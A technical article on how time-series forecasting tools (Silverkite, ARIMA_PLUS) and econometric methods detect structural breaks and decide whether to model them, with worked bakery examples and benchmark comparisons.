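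Greykite lets the user take the first estimates from least squares, ridge regression or a plain lasso. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, tends to produce the second situation because it spreads an effect across similar terms. If the first estimates come from a plain lasso, *The adaptive and the thresholded Lasso* (2010) explains that a variable estimated at zero is excluded from the second stage, so a real change that the first lasso missed cannot be recovered. Silverkite reweights only once, whereas the lasso that Grantham and colleagues use reweights many times.

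One change can still appear at several neighbouring dates, so when detections are too close together, a final filter keeps only the one with the larger change of slope. If the lasso finds slope changes of −4 on 1 March and −2 on 16 March, and the minimum distance is 30 days, only 1 March remains. Silverkite then estimates the size of the change again in the forecasting regression, so the −2 is not lost.

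### How many changepoints it finds

LinkedIn's tutorial *Changepoint Detection* runs the search on the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia page about the American football player Peyton Manning, from December 2007 to January 2016. With the default settings, it finds 23 trend changepoints, which the tutorial suggests may be too many. It then averages the data by week, uses 25 candidate changepoints and more yearly Fourier terms, and allows no changepoints in the last 20% of the data. This gives 15 changepoints, a result LinkedIn considers better.

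About 20 of the 25 candidate changepoints fall in the permitted part of the record, roughly 16 weeks apart. The lasso kept 15 of them, and the first ten it kept have the same spacing, so they are consecutive candidates. The trend therefore changes slope about every four months for three years, which looks more like gradual movement than a series of separate events. The changes may instead reflect football-season variation that the yearly terms did not capture.

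The user can set the strength of the penalty from 0 to 1, where 1 removes every changepoint, or let the software choose the value that gives the best predictions in cross-validation.

### The forecasting regression

Silverkite then discards the lasso's estimates and keeps only the dates. It fits a new regression to the original, unaveraged data, with a hinge term for each detected date, seasonal terms, holidays, recent values of the series and any outside variables the user supplies. LinkedIn recommends ridge regression for this stage, which reduces the effect of a false changepoint without removing it.

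Separating detection from fitting gives the analyst more control than Prophet does. Prophet's penalty on slope changes also applies to dates that the analyst supplies. In Silverkite, dates that the analyst adds go straight to the second regression, and by default the software drops any detected date that lies too close to one of them. The analyst can also skip the search, in which case LinkedIn's documentation page *Changepoints* advises using at most three changepoints.

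But the second regression and the uncertainty range are both calculated as if the detected dates were certain. Silverkite sets the range from the model's errors on past data, grouped by features such as the day of the week. The range is therefore wider on days that are hard to predict, but the formula has no term for the horizon or for a future change of slope. In the earlier 250-day example, with noise of 50 a day, the 80% range would be about ±64 both 30 and 90 days ahead. Prophet's simulation with the tight prior gave ±65 at 30 days and ±85 at 90 days.

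### Changes in the seasonal pattern

After the trend search, Silverkite subtracts the estimated trend and looks for changes in what remains. At every candidate date t_k it adds a second copy of the Fourier terms, multiplied by an indicator that is 0 up to that date and 1 afterwards:

seasonality(t) = S_0(t) + Σ_k [1 if t > t_k, otherwise 0]·S_k(t)

S_0 is the original pattern, and each later S_k is a full set of sines and cosines that describes how the pattern changed at t_k. If all the coefficients in S_k are zero, the pattern did not change at t_k. The current pattern is the sum of S_0 and every change so far.

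The shop that began Sunday trading gained 120 sales on Sundays and lost 20 on each other day. If d counts the days since Sunday, the change is exactly

40·[ cos(2πd/7) + cos(4πd/7) + cos(6πd/7) ]

which gives 120 when d is 0 and −20 on every other day. Three cosine terms therefore change by 40 each, and the three sine terms stay the same.

With three weekly and five yearly sine-cosine pairs, this approach adds 16 coefficients for each candidate changepoint. The Peyton Manning series, with a candidate every 60 days in the first 80% of the record, would need more than 600 coefficients for about 3,000 daily values. Silverkite again uses the adaptive lasso to remove most of these coefficients.

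The ordinary and adaptive lasso penalise each coefficient separately, so one nonzero coefficient is enough to make a date a changepoint. The group lasso penalises the square root of the sum of squares of a set of coefficients, so it keeps or removes the whole set together. In a post on coefficients that vary over time, the clothing retailer Stitch Fix (2017) recommends penalties on individual coefficients when only a few change at once, and describes the group lasso as a way to let all of them change at a few dates.

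A new weekly pattern usually changes several Fourier coefficients, which favours the group lasso. The ordinary lasso's penalty also depends on which day the software counts from. If it counts from Monday instead of Sunday, the same change at the shop involves all six terms, with coefficients between 9 and 39 in absolute value. Their absolute values add up to 158 instead of 120, so the penalty is larger. With the adaptive weights, each nonzero term adds about the same penalty whatever its size, so the penalty doubles. The group lasso's measure of the change is 69 in both cases.

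The ordinary lasso is better than the group lasso at finding a change that affects one coefficient. Suppose the six estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1, and the analyst sets each penalty to give a 5% chance of a false detection at a date without a change. The ordinary lasso then keeps any estimate above 2.63, and the group lasso keeps all six if their group measure exceeds 3.55. If all six estimates are 1.8, the group measure is 4.4, so only the group lasso detects the change. If one estimate is 3.2 and the other five are zero, the group measure is 3.2, so only the ordinary lasso detects it.

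Silverkite searches once for trend changes and then once for seasonal changes, whereas BFAST alternates between the two searches until the results stop changing. The difference matters when the size of the yearly swing changes. Suppose the swing doubles from 200 to 400 halfway through a long record. Silverkite's trend search assumes a fixed yearly pattern and fits a swing of about 300, which leaves a wave of about 100 in every year. Closely spaced hinge terms in the trend can follow that wave, leaving less of the seasonal change for the second search to detect.

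The seasonal component can also jump at a changepoint, while the trend can only bend. When the bakery loses its supermarket customer, a new yearly wave that begins at its lowest point could fit the sudden drop better than a bend in the trend. That wave rises again half a year later, so the forecast would show sales recovering even though the customer had not returned. As in Prophet, a step regressor prevents this.

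LinkedIn's tutorial also shows seasonality changepoints that the data cannot support. The default search of the Peyton Manning series detects new yearly patterns in February, April and June 2008, all within six months of the start of the record. BFAST's minimum segment length would rule out dates this early, but LinkedIn's recommended limits apply only to the end of the record.

### Washington's shared bicycles

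Hosseini and colleagues demonstrate the method on the number of rides in Washington, D.C.'s bike-sharing scheme, with four settings that limit the search.

Silverkite averages the data over three days. This only weakens the weekly cycle, which weekly averages would remove completely. For the shop with Sunday trading, a block that includes a Sunday is 27 above normal and any other block is 20 below. These ripples are too short for a trend that can bend only every 15 days to follow closely. Three-day averages also give the search more than twice as many points as weekly averages would, so 30 days of data yield ten points instead of four.

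Candidate trend changepoints are placed every 15 days, so a real change is at most about a week from one. The record covers about eight years, which gives nearly 200 candidates, whereas Prophet would place its 25 about three months apart. With candidates this close together, neighbouring hinge terms are almost identical, which is why the merging step matters.

They allow no trend changepoint in the last 30 days, because a slope fitted to fewer days is too uncertain to extend. In a record of this length, Prophet's default would exclude the last 19 months. In the earlier example where growth slowed 30 days before the end of a 250-day record, Silverkite with this setting could place a changepoint at or near the right date, while Prophet's last candidate was 20 days too early. The setting allows less data after the last changepoint than LinkedIn generally advises, which is about two months when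 forecasting a few months ahead.

No seasonality changepoint is allowed in the last 365 days, so that the data after any change in the yearly pattern cover every season at least once. This limit is unnecessarily strict for a weekly pattern, which repeats about eight times in two months, but Greykite applies a single setting to all seasonal components. If Sunday trading began 50 days before the end of the data, for example, Silverkite could not detect the change.

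The bike data in the 2022 paper change in both trend and seasonality, the two kinds of change Silverkite detects. The yearly swing in rides grows until 2017 and then shrinks, and the fitted trend rises and then falls slightly after a few detected changepoints. The paper does not compare the forecast with one from a model without those changepoints.

### A yearly cycle in a short record

LinkedIn's documentation warns that, with only one year of data, a very flexible trend can become confused with the yearly cycle. For example, a shop with no trend might have daily sales that follow a smooth wave, from 800 on 1 January to 1,200 at the start of July and back to 800 at the end of December. A trend line that rises by 2.7 a day until the middle of the year and then falls by 2.7 a day explains 98.6% of the variation in that year. Extending this line into the next year gives falling sales, whereas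 repeating the wave gives sales that rise again until July.

| Days after the end of the data | Yearly wave | Trend with one bend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 826 | 677 | 149 |
| 90 | 996 | 517 | 479 |
| 180 | 1,200 | 277 | 923 |

A model without yearly terms fits the rise and fall as a bend in the trend. Silverkite's trend search includes yearly terms and does not penalise them, so it would attribute the rise and fall to the season, which is correct in this case. But suppose another shop's sales rose until July and then fell because a rival opened. A yearly wave explains 98.6% of a straight rise and fall too, so the same regression would forecast a recovery the following spring. With unpenalised yearly terms, the method can mistake a trend change for seasonality instead of the reverse, and the data are not enough to tell the two apart.

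Eighteen months of data include a second spring but no second autumn, so the model can fit a drop caused by the rival as part of the yearly cycle. Two years of data cover every season twice and show whether the July peak came back. Hosseini and colleagues therefore recommend at least two years of training data for daily series. Two years are still too few to detect a change in the yearly pattern. BFAST needs at least four because its minimum segment is two years.

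### What the benchmarks measure

The 2021 paper compares Silverkite with Prophet and an automatic ARIMA on three daily datasets. The figures are mean absolute percentage errors.

| Days ahead | Silverkite | Prophet | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.97% | 64.78% | 41.83% |
| 7 | 53.52% | 56.98% | 55.82% |

Silverkite's error is 37% below Prophet's one day ahead and 6% below it a week ahead. Compared with ARIMA's, it is 2% and 4% lower. The percentage errors are large, which suggests that some actual values are close to zero. A forecast of 10 is 400% off when the outcome is 2, and if the forecasts for nine other days are each 10% off, the average error for the ten days is 49%. A few small actual values can therefore determine which method has the lowest average error.

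The 2022 paper therefore replaced this measure with one that divides the average error by the error that a simple forecast, such as repeating the value from a week earlier, made on the training data. Lower is better, and 1 means the error is as large as the simple forecast's. Across hourly, daily and monthly data, Silverkite had the lowest error in 20 of 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, and ARIMA with seasonal terms had the lowest in the other four. The daily results were as follows.

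| Data | Silverkite, 1 day | Prophet, 1 day | Silverkite, 30 days | Prophet, 30 days | ARIMA, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning page views | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.842 | 1.116 |
| Washington bike rides | 0.843 | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.029 | 1.166 |
| San Francisco road traffic | 0.712 | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.874 | 2.354 |
| Bitcoin transactions | 1.557 | 3.438 | 2.392 | 3.554 | 2.184 |

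Silverkite's average error is 21% below Prophet's at 30 days, but most of that gap comes from Bitcoin. For the other three series together, Silverkite's error is 17% lower one day ahead and 5% lower 30 days ahead. The advantage shrinks as the horizon grows, which suggests that it comes from Silverkite's use of recent values, since these help most with the next day's forecast. Better changepoints should help more at 30 days, because the error from a wrong slope grows with time. On the bike data, where both the trend and the seasonality change, the gap at 30 days is only 2%.

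The traffic series comes closest in the benchmark to testing a short history. It covers two years, and the tests use the second, so the earliest forecasts use about one year of data, half of what Hosseini and colleagues recommend. Silverkite still did slightly better than Prophet on this series, but one series with a stable pattern gives little evidence about short histories that contain a break.

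Neither paper isolates the contribution of the changepoints. That would require running Silverkite with detection switched off, on the same data and with the same recent values and holidays. Comparing Silverkite with Prophet would not isolate it well, because Prophet has its own trend changepoints and lacks several of Silverkite's other features.

The evidence from LinkedIn's own use has the same gap. By 2022 the company had used Greykite for more than twenty purposes, including setting advertising revenue targets and deciding how many servers to run. In an internal test on revenue data, Greykite's errors were 75% lower than Prophet's. Its revenue forecasts for the next half-year also beat those staff made by hand. Hosseini and colleagues say this was because recent values and changepoint detection together helped the forecasts pick up faster growth earlier.

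Independent tests of Silverkite are scarce, and it has far fewer users than Prophet. According to pepy.tech's *greykite*, people and automated systems downloaded Greykite, the library that includes Silverkite, about 6,300 times in 30 days in mid-2026, compared with millions of downloads for Prophet. LinkedIn's changelog lists version 1.0.0 in January 2024, and most downloads are now of version 1.1.0.

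*Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026) indirectly supports modelling seasonal change, although it does not include Silverkite. It compares forecasting methods on simulated series, including some whose seasonal pattern evolves. Methods that adjust for the season with fixed indices, one constant effect per month or quarter, failed on those series. In its worst scenario, a combination of methods that included one of these had about three times the error of the best method. A method that lets the pattern change has a clear advantage in such cases, provided that enough data follow the change to estimate the new pattern.

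## ARIMA_PLUS: removing the break from the history

ARIMA_PLUS is the forecasting tool in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. Google published its method in October 2025. A single query can forecast up to 100 million series, so nobody can check each one for breaks by eye. Prophet and Silverkite put bends into the trend, whereas ARIMA_PLUS shifts the older data to line up with the recent data and then fits an ordinary model to the adjusted series.

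An earlier Google system for forecasting search queries and YouTube viewing also adjusted old data for level changes. Tassone and Rohani (2017), in *Our quest for robust time series forecasting at scale*, say this gives "a longer effective time series" and often makes the trend easier to estimate.

### The order of the steps

ARIMA_PLUS processes a series in steps, each using the output of the one before. It first fills gaps in the data and, if the user has asked for holiday effects, subtracts them. It then removes spikes, seasonal patterns, and breaks in level and slope, in that order. An ARIMA model forecasts the remaining series. Finally, the system adds back the seasonal and holiday effects but not the breaks, because the cleaned series is already at the current level.

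ARIMA_PLUS looks for breaks after it estimates the seasonal pattern, so that an ordinary summer peak does not look like a level shift. The seasonal estimate therefore comes from data that still contain the break, which is how the felled forest distorted the estimate in the BFAST section. BFAST then re-estimates the seasonal pattern, while ARIMA_PLUS makes one pass. Its seasonal step lets the trend move and can give outliers less weight, which should limit the distortion.

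Google Cloud's reference page, *The CREATE MODEL statement for ARIMA_PLUS models*, lists the break step before holidays and seasonality, though the list may not give the order in which the steps run. If it does, breaks are less likely to distort the seasonal estimate, but seasonal swings are more likely to be mistaken for breaks.

### Telling a spike from a shift

To find spikes, ARIMA_PLUS runs double exponential smoothing over the series once forwards in time and once backwards. The smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and slope and updates both with each value. A value counts as a spike only if it is far above the estimate in both runs or far below it in both.

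Suppose the bakery normally sells 1,000 loaves a day. If it closes early one day and sells 700, that day is about 300 below both the earlier and the later days, so it is a spike. If sales fall to 700 for good, the first day at the new level is 300 below the earlier days but in line with the later ones. The last day at the old level is in line with the earlier days but 300 above the later ones. Neither day is a spike, so the fall stays in the data for the break step.

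The backward pass needs a few values before its estimates settle, so for the latest stretch of the series the system uses the forward pass alone. There, a spike and a shift look the same. If the bakery lost its supermarket customer two days ago, the system can mark both days as spikes and replace them with values near 1,000, which makes the forecast 300 too high every day. If the two days were only early closures and the system left them alone, a forecast that starts from the latest value would be 300 too low. Forecasters had to make the same choice for many series in spring 2020.

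Removing spikes can also delete events that will happen again. Google forecast the 2022 views of the Wikipedia page about Google I/O, its annual conference, from data for 2017 to 2021. The system keeps spikes that recur every year, but the conference date varies within May, and the system removed most of its effect. The forecast missed the May 2022 peak. When Google supplied the conference dates as a custom holiday, the average error over three days around the event fell by 58%.

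### Finding the change period

The break step makes a short forecast from every date in the series, using only the data before that date, and adds up the errors over the next m values. It then repeats this on the reversed series. Suppose the bakery's sales fall from 1,000 to 700 overnight after day 10, m is 4, and each short forecast simply repeats the last value. The sizes of the total errors are as follows.

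| Day | Sales | Total error of the forward forecast starting that day | Total error of the backward forecast starting that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,200 |
| 11 | 700 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 12 | 700 | 0 | 600 |
| 13 | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| 14 | 700 | 0 | 0 |

The system identifies unusually large totals by converting them all to robust z-scores, which usually measure each total's distance from the median in units of the typical distance. Suppose a record has 100 totals, including the four large ones in the table, and noise gives the rest a standard deviation of 20. The four large totals would raise the ordinary standard deviation to about 163, so the total of 300 would score only 1.7. Its robust z-score would be about 14.

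Days 8 to 11 are therefore possible starts of a change, and days 10 to 13 are possible ends. The system pairs starts with ends that follow within m days and merges overlapping pairs, which gives one change period from day 8 to day 13. A start or end without a match gets a window of length m.

The result is a window rather than a date, which suits gradual changes. Google Cloud's *The ML.DETECT_CHANGE_POINTS function* documents a stand-alone tool that also reports windows. On New York taxi rides for 2019 and 2020, it finds two, each 17 days long. One covers 6 to 22 March 2020, when ridership collapsed, and the other covers 19 December 2019 to 4 January 2020. Google Cloud describes the second as a small overall decrease, but it spans the Christmas holidays, so it may well be a false break. ARIMA_PLUS has the same weakness unless the user switches on holiday effects, which are off by default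 and need more than a year of data.

### Moving the old data

ARIMA_PLUS then blanks the values in the change period and treats the stretches on either side as stable. It fits a straight line to each stretch and uses a Chow test to check whether the two lines differ. If the older line is a1 + b1·t and the newer one is a2 + b2·t, the older data become

cleaned(t) = y(t) − [ (a1 − a2) + (b1 − b2)·t ]

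ARIMA_PLUS extends the new trend line backwards and moves each older value so that it is as far from this line as it was from the old one. It leaves the most recent segment unchanged and fills the blanked period by interpolation.

Google does not mention raising the Chow test's threshold to allow for the search that found the dates.

Suppose the bakery's sales are 1,000 + t on day t, so that they grow by one loaf a day, and drop by 300 after day 200. The trend lines before and after the drop have the same slope and their intercepts differ by 300, so the system subtracts 300 from sales on each day through day 200. Sales on day 1 change from 1,001 to 701.

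How much the adjustment helps depends on the ARIMA model. One simple model starts from the latest value and adds a drift, the average daily change in the history. Without the adjustment, sales go from 1,001 to 950 in 249 steps, which gives a drift of −0.2 a day. With it, they go from 701 to 950, which gives the correct drift of 1. The unadjusted drop also raises the model's estimate of day-to-day randomness. If the daily changes otherwise have a standard deviation of 10, the drop raises it to about 21. The table's central figures come from the example without noise, and its ranges leave out uncertainty about the drift.

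| Days ahead | Sales if growth continues | Forecast without adjustment | Forecast with adjustment | 80% range without | 80% range with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 951 | 950 | 951 | ±27 | ±13 |
| 30 | 980 | 944 | 980 | ±151 | ±70 |
| 90 | 1,040 | 932 | 1,040 | ±261 | ±122 |

Both forecasts start at about the right level, and the gap between them comes from the slope.

### What the older data still contribute

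After the adjustment, the older data contain no independent information about the current level or slope. The ARIMA model can still use them to estimate how large the noise is and how long a disturbance lasts, which takes many observations. If the bakery dropped its first 200 days, it would have only 50 days left for these estimates.

A false break does more harm here than in Silverkite, where ridge regression can shrink a spurious bend. Suppose a 250-day series has a noise standard deviation of 50 and no break, but the system treats the last 30 days as a new regime. It then tilts the first 220 days to match a slope estimated from only those 30. After 90 days, the error in this slope alone will typically put the forecast off by about 95, compared with 4 for a slope fitted to all 250 days. A forecaster who had dropped the old data would make a similar error but would know that the slope rested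 on 30 days, whereas in the rewritten series all 250 days appear to support it.

Google Cloud's *Forecast a single time series with an ARIMA_PLUS univariate model* shows how much removing a break can change the history. The data are one year of daily visits to the website of Google's merchandise store. The system subtracts 1,205 visits from each of the first days of August 2016, which leaves 506 of the 1,711 visits on the first day. On Thursday 4 August 2016 the site had 3,161 visits, or 1,956 after the subtraction. The forecast for Thursday 3 August 2017 is 2,621, which is 17% below the original count for that day in 2016 and 34% above the cleaned count.

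This would happen if visits climbed gradually and then dropped abruptly, because the system removes the drop and keeps the climb. The fitted model in the tutorial's Python output has zero drift, so the artificial rise does not continue into the forecast, though it could have with a different model.

Removing the break also narrows the uncertainty range, because ARIMA_PLUS calculates the range from the noise left after cleaning. In the store's forecast, the standard error is 241 visits for 3 August and 431 for 31 August. Another step of 1,205 visits would be 2.8 standard errors from the forecast at the end of the month. Under a normal distribution, a deviation that large should happen about once in 200 times, although the year of data had just contained a step of that size.

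If the bakery had a drop of 300 about once every 250 days, there would be a 30% chance of at least one in the next 90 days. The 80% range of ±122 would then contain the outcome only about 57% of the time. Prophet's simulation does let past changes widen the range, but it spreads their effect over too many small changes.

Tassone and Rohani's forecast of Turkey's electricity use shows the risk. They cleaned the history, then forecast 30 months ahead from the middle of 2006. The middle half of the weekly errors lay between −1.2% and 1.5% until the recession reached Turkey in about September 2008, and then the forecast went wrong. They recommend checking how often past outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges.

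ARIMA_PLUS removes breaks and spikes by default, and the user can switch off each step separately. A related function that only displays the trend does not remove breaks by default, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TREND function*.

### A seasonal pattern that drifts

ARIMA_PLUS has no changepoints in seasonality. It estimates the seasonal pattern with STL, a procedure that smooths each part of the cycle over time. For a weekly pattern, STL smooths the Monday values across weeks, then the Tuesday values, and so on. A shorter smoothing window lets the pattern change faster from week to week, while a very long one gives a fixed pattern, as in Prophet.

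The system also forecasts the drift by splitting the weekly pattern into seven series, one per weekday, and extending each with a trend model such as double exponential smoothing. Google had seen two kinds of change in its data that a fixed set of Fourier terms does not describe. In some series the gap between Mondays and Sundays widened over the years, and in others it was larger in winter than in summer.

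This method handles gradual change better than sudden change. When the shop began trading on Sundays, its Sunday sales jumped by 120. Smoothing over several weeks makes the jump look like a climb, which a trend model may extend. If the smoothed Sunday effect is still rising by 20 a week at the end of the data, an undamped forecast four weeks ahead adds another 80, which may be far too much. Silverkite's seasonal changepoints avoid this by fitting a new fixed pattern.

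### The Monash benchmark

Google tested ARIMA_PLUS with its default settings on the 42 datasets of a public collection. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) introduced the collection and published the results of standard methods on it for comparison. Google took the other models' scores from the archive and compared more than 20 models using the same kind of scaled error as Silverkite's 2022 tests. The comparison covered 41 datasets because the other lacked scores for most models.

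ARIMA_PLUS had the lowest average error, 17% better than the next model. It came first on 11 datasets and in the top five on 19. Its average rank was 8.5, against 9.6 for the runner-up, so no method was close to best on every dataset. The differences between methods were uneven across datasets.

| Dataset | ARIMA_PLUS | Exponential smoothing | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 hourly (414 series) | 1.074 | 26.690 | 1.776 |
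| M4 monthly (48,000) | 0.939 | 0.948 | 1.367 |
| M4 daily (4,227) | 1.515 | 1.239 | 3.698 |
| COVID-19, daily (266) | 8.043 | 5.326 | 12.770 |
| Bitcoin, daily (18) | 5.798 | 2.718 | 11.089 |
| Sunspots, daily (1) | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.852 |

Google averaged the errors across datasets with the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a near-zero error on one dataset lowers the average a lot. The sunspot dataset is a single series with a 30-day test. Google's error figures for it are possible only if the forecast was zero every day and the actual value was zero on 29 days and 2 on the other. This one result improves the average for ARIMA_PLUS relative to exponential smoothing by about 11%. The 17% lead is over the runner-up, which may not have been exponential smoothing, but it probably depends a good deal on a few datasets like this one.

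The benchmark does not isolate the effect of the break step, because Google varied only the number of ARIMA terms and the number of recent observations that the trend model uses. ARIMA_PLUS did better than exponential smoothing on many datasets and worse on the COVID-19 and Bitcoin series, where one would expect trends to change most. However, the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the handling of breaks. Running the 42 datasets again with the adjustment switched off would show its effect, and would require changing only one option.

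The test of the second setting offers a hint about how much the adjustment matters. Raising the limit from 128 recent observations to 2,048 reduced the average error by only 1.86% and increased training time by about 58%. The adjustment helps the trend model mainly by making observations from before the break usable. If 128 observations are nearly as good as 2,048, a series with 128 observations after its last break would lose little if the trend model ignored everything earlier. Many of the benchmark's series are shorter than 128 observations, so the average is weaker evidence about them, and the adjustment could help most when a short series has a recent break.

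## 130 US economic series: when a detected break is worth modelling

Silverkite and ARIMA_PLUS change the forecast whenever their search reports a break. But modelling a real break may not improve the forecast if the break is too small or too recent. Econometricians have worked out how large a break must be before discarding the earlier data improves the forecast. Boot and Pick (2019) turned this threshold into a test in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* and applied it to 130 monthly series on the US economy. The standard test reported two to three times as many breaks as theirs.

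### When old data help

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that a forecaster who knows about a break should often still use some data from before it. The older data bias the forecast towards the old regime, but they also reduce the random error in the model's estimates.

The simplest case is a series that varies around a constant mean, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose the mean shifts by δ after n1 observations, and n2 more observations follow, making T in total. The forecaster predicts the next value with an average of past values. If the average covers only the data after the break, it is right on average and has variance σ²/n2, so

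MSFE(after the break) = σ² + σ²/n2

The first σ² is the noise in the value being forecast, which no method can remove. If the average covers everything, it has the smaller variance σ²/T, but the old values move it away from the new mean by δ·n1/T:

MSFE(all data) = σ² + σ²/T + (δ·n1/T)²

Using all the data gives the smaller error if

δ² < σ²·T/(n1·n2) = σ²·(1/n1 + 1/n2)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two segments' averages, so the forecaster should ignore a shift smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With 100 observations before the break and 20 after, the threshold is 0.245σ. For a bakery's daily sales, where σ is 50 loaves, that is 12 loaves a day. With only five days after the break, it is 23 loaves.

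Near the threshold, it hardly matters whether a forecaster keeps or drops the data from before the break, but far from it one mistake can be much worse than the other. With 100 observations before the possible break and 20 after it, dropping the old data when there is no shift raises the MSFE by 4%, while keeping them when there is a shift of one σ raises it by 62%. A forecaster who knows the date of a possible break should therefore lean towards dropping the earlier data. Most forecasters have to estimate the date, which changes the calculation considerably.

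For regressions in general, Pesaran and Timmermann proved that the best window contains a larger share of old data if the coefficients changed little, if the noise grew at the break, or if few observations follow the break. The noise matters because when it grows, old observations are more precise than new ones. If it shrank, old observations can make forecasts worse even when the mean has not changed. The proof assumes that the predictors are independent of the errors. This excludes models that predict a series from its own past values, so Pesaran and Timmermann studied those by simulation.

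### How many observations a new slope needs

A new slope takes much longer to estimate than a new level. If a forecaster fits a separate line to the n observations after a break, the variance of the line at a future date is

σ²·[ 1/n + d²/S ], with S = n(n² − 1)/12

where d is the distance from the middle of the segment to the forecast date. With ten observations and a forecast 30 steps ahead, d is 34.5 and S is 82.5, so the standard error is 3.8σ. With 60 observations it is 0.46σ.

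The table compares this with the standard error of a new average. It also gives the smallest change worth modelling if 100 observations precede the break and its date is known. For the slope, this is the change at which a separate line forecasts 30 steps ahead more accurately than a single line through all the data, when the trend bends without jumping.

| Observations after the break | Standard error of new average | Smallest level shift worth modelling | Standard error of new line, 30 steps ahead | Smallest slope change worth modelling |
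|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.33σ | 3.8σ | 0.102σ per step |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 0.24σ | 1.5σ | 0.037σ per step |
| 60 | 0.13σ | 0.16σ | 0.46σ | 0.010σ per step |

Going from 10 to 60 observations after a break halves the threshold for modelling a level shift and cuts the threshold for a slope change by about 90%. If the noise is 50 a day, a slope change is worth modelling if it exceeds 5.1 a day after 10 days, 1.8 after 20 and 0.5 after 60. The fall in growth from 10 to 4 a day in the earlier example is clearly worth modelling after 20 days. Prophet and Silverkite apply fixed bans on late changepoints, regardless of the size of the change.

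### Choosing where the data start

The usual remedy is to estimate the date of the last break and fit the model only to the data after it, which econometricians call the post-break window. Pesaran and Timmermann compared this approach with several alternatives.

The trade-off window adds some older observations to those after the break. For a shift in a mean, the best share of old data in the window is σ²/(2·n2·δ²), unless that exceeds the share available. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n2 is the number of observations after the shift, and δ is the size of the shift. With 20 observations after a shift of 0.25σ, the best share is 40%, or 13 old observations. After a shift of 0.5σ it is 10%, or two. To use the formula, the forecaster has to estimate δ from the same few observations that made the post-break window unreliable.

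Cross-validation chooses the estimation window without needing the size or date of the break. The forecaster sets aside the last quarter of the data, forecasts each value in it from windows with every possible starting date, and keeps the starting date with the smallest average error. Pesaran and Timmermann required each window to contain at least 10% of the data before the first test forecast. With 100 observations, the chosen window cannot start after observation 65, so it will include some data from before the break if the break is later than that.

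A forecaster can also make a separate forecast from the data after each possible starting date and average the results. This gives recent observations more weight because they appear in more of the data windows. With four observations, the windows contain the last one, two, three or four values. If each forecast is the mean of its window, the latest value gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 52%, and the earlier ones get 27%, 15% and 6%.

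Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series that depend on their previous value and on one predictor. In the table, each series has 100 observations, and the effect of the predictor rises halfway through from 1 to either 1.5 or 2. Each figure is the one-step-ahead MSFE divided by that of a model fitted to all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Change in the predictor's effect | Post-break window, estimated date | Trade-off window, estimated date | Cross-validation, no date | Average over windows, no date |
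|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| From 1 to 1.5 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.493 | 0.546 |

When nothing changed, each remedy raised the error by 2% to 3%. For the small change, the methods that don't use a break date did best, because the break test often missed the change or misdated it. The large change was easy to date, and the post-break window did best. The trade-off window is better in theory, but it did slightly worse than the post-break window in both cases because errors in the estimated size of the break outweighed the gain. When the large change came at observation 75, cross-validation had a relative error of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the post-break window.

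### Weighting the old data instead of dropping it

A window gives every observation in it the same weight and the rest none. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived the weights that minimise the one-step-ahead MSFE. For a single shift in the mean, these weights are constant on each side of the break, small before it and larger after it.

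Boot and Pick showed that this is equivalent to mixing the two forecasts from the derivation above. Let ζ be the squared ratio of the shift to the standard error of its estimate:

ζ = δ² / [ σ²·(1/n1 + 1/n2) ]

The forecast from all the data gets the weight 1/(1 + ζ), and the forecast from the post-break window gets ζ/(1 + ζ). At the threshold, ζ is 1, so each forecast gets half the weight. The next table shows how much each method's MSFE exceeds the unavoidable σ² when there are 100 observations before the break and 20 after, and the forecaster knows the date and size of the shift.

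| Shift | All data | Post-break window | Trade-off window | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1σ | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.25σ | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5σ | 18.2% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 1σ | 70.3% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The weights help most near the threshold, where the excess error falls by about 40%. For larger shifts, they do little better than dropping the old data.

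With two breaks, the observations in the latest regime may not get the largest weights. Suppose a series has 100 observations, and its mean was 0.5σ below the current level for the first 30 and 1.5σ above it for the next 30. The best weights are 1.4% for each of the first 30 observations, 0.5% for each of the next 30, and 1.1% for each of the last 40. Observations in the first regime get the largest weights because their low values offset the bias from the high values in the second.

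Calculating the optimal weights requires the date and size of each break, and Pesaran and colleagues found that errors in the date usually matter more than errors in the size. They therefore averaged the optimal weights over all possible dates of a single break. In a long series, these robust weights are approximately proportional to −ln(1 − t/T) for observation t of T, so they rise smoothly towards the present. For a simple mean, averaging over windows gives almost the same weights.

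Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) extend these ideas in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* by giving each interval between breaks its own weight, which reduced the forecast error in their simulations. The University of Kansas' *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (2022) describes a combined estimator by Shahnaz Parsaeian, which is also designed to minimise MSFE when there may be breaks.

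### The cost of not knowing the date

Pesaran and colleagues simulated series of 100 observations in which the mean shifts with only five observations left. The figures are again MSFEs relative to the MSFE of a forecast that uses all the data.

| Method | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window, true date | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
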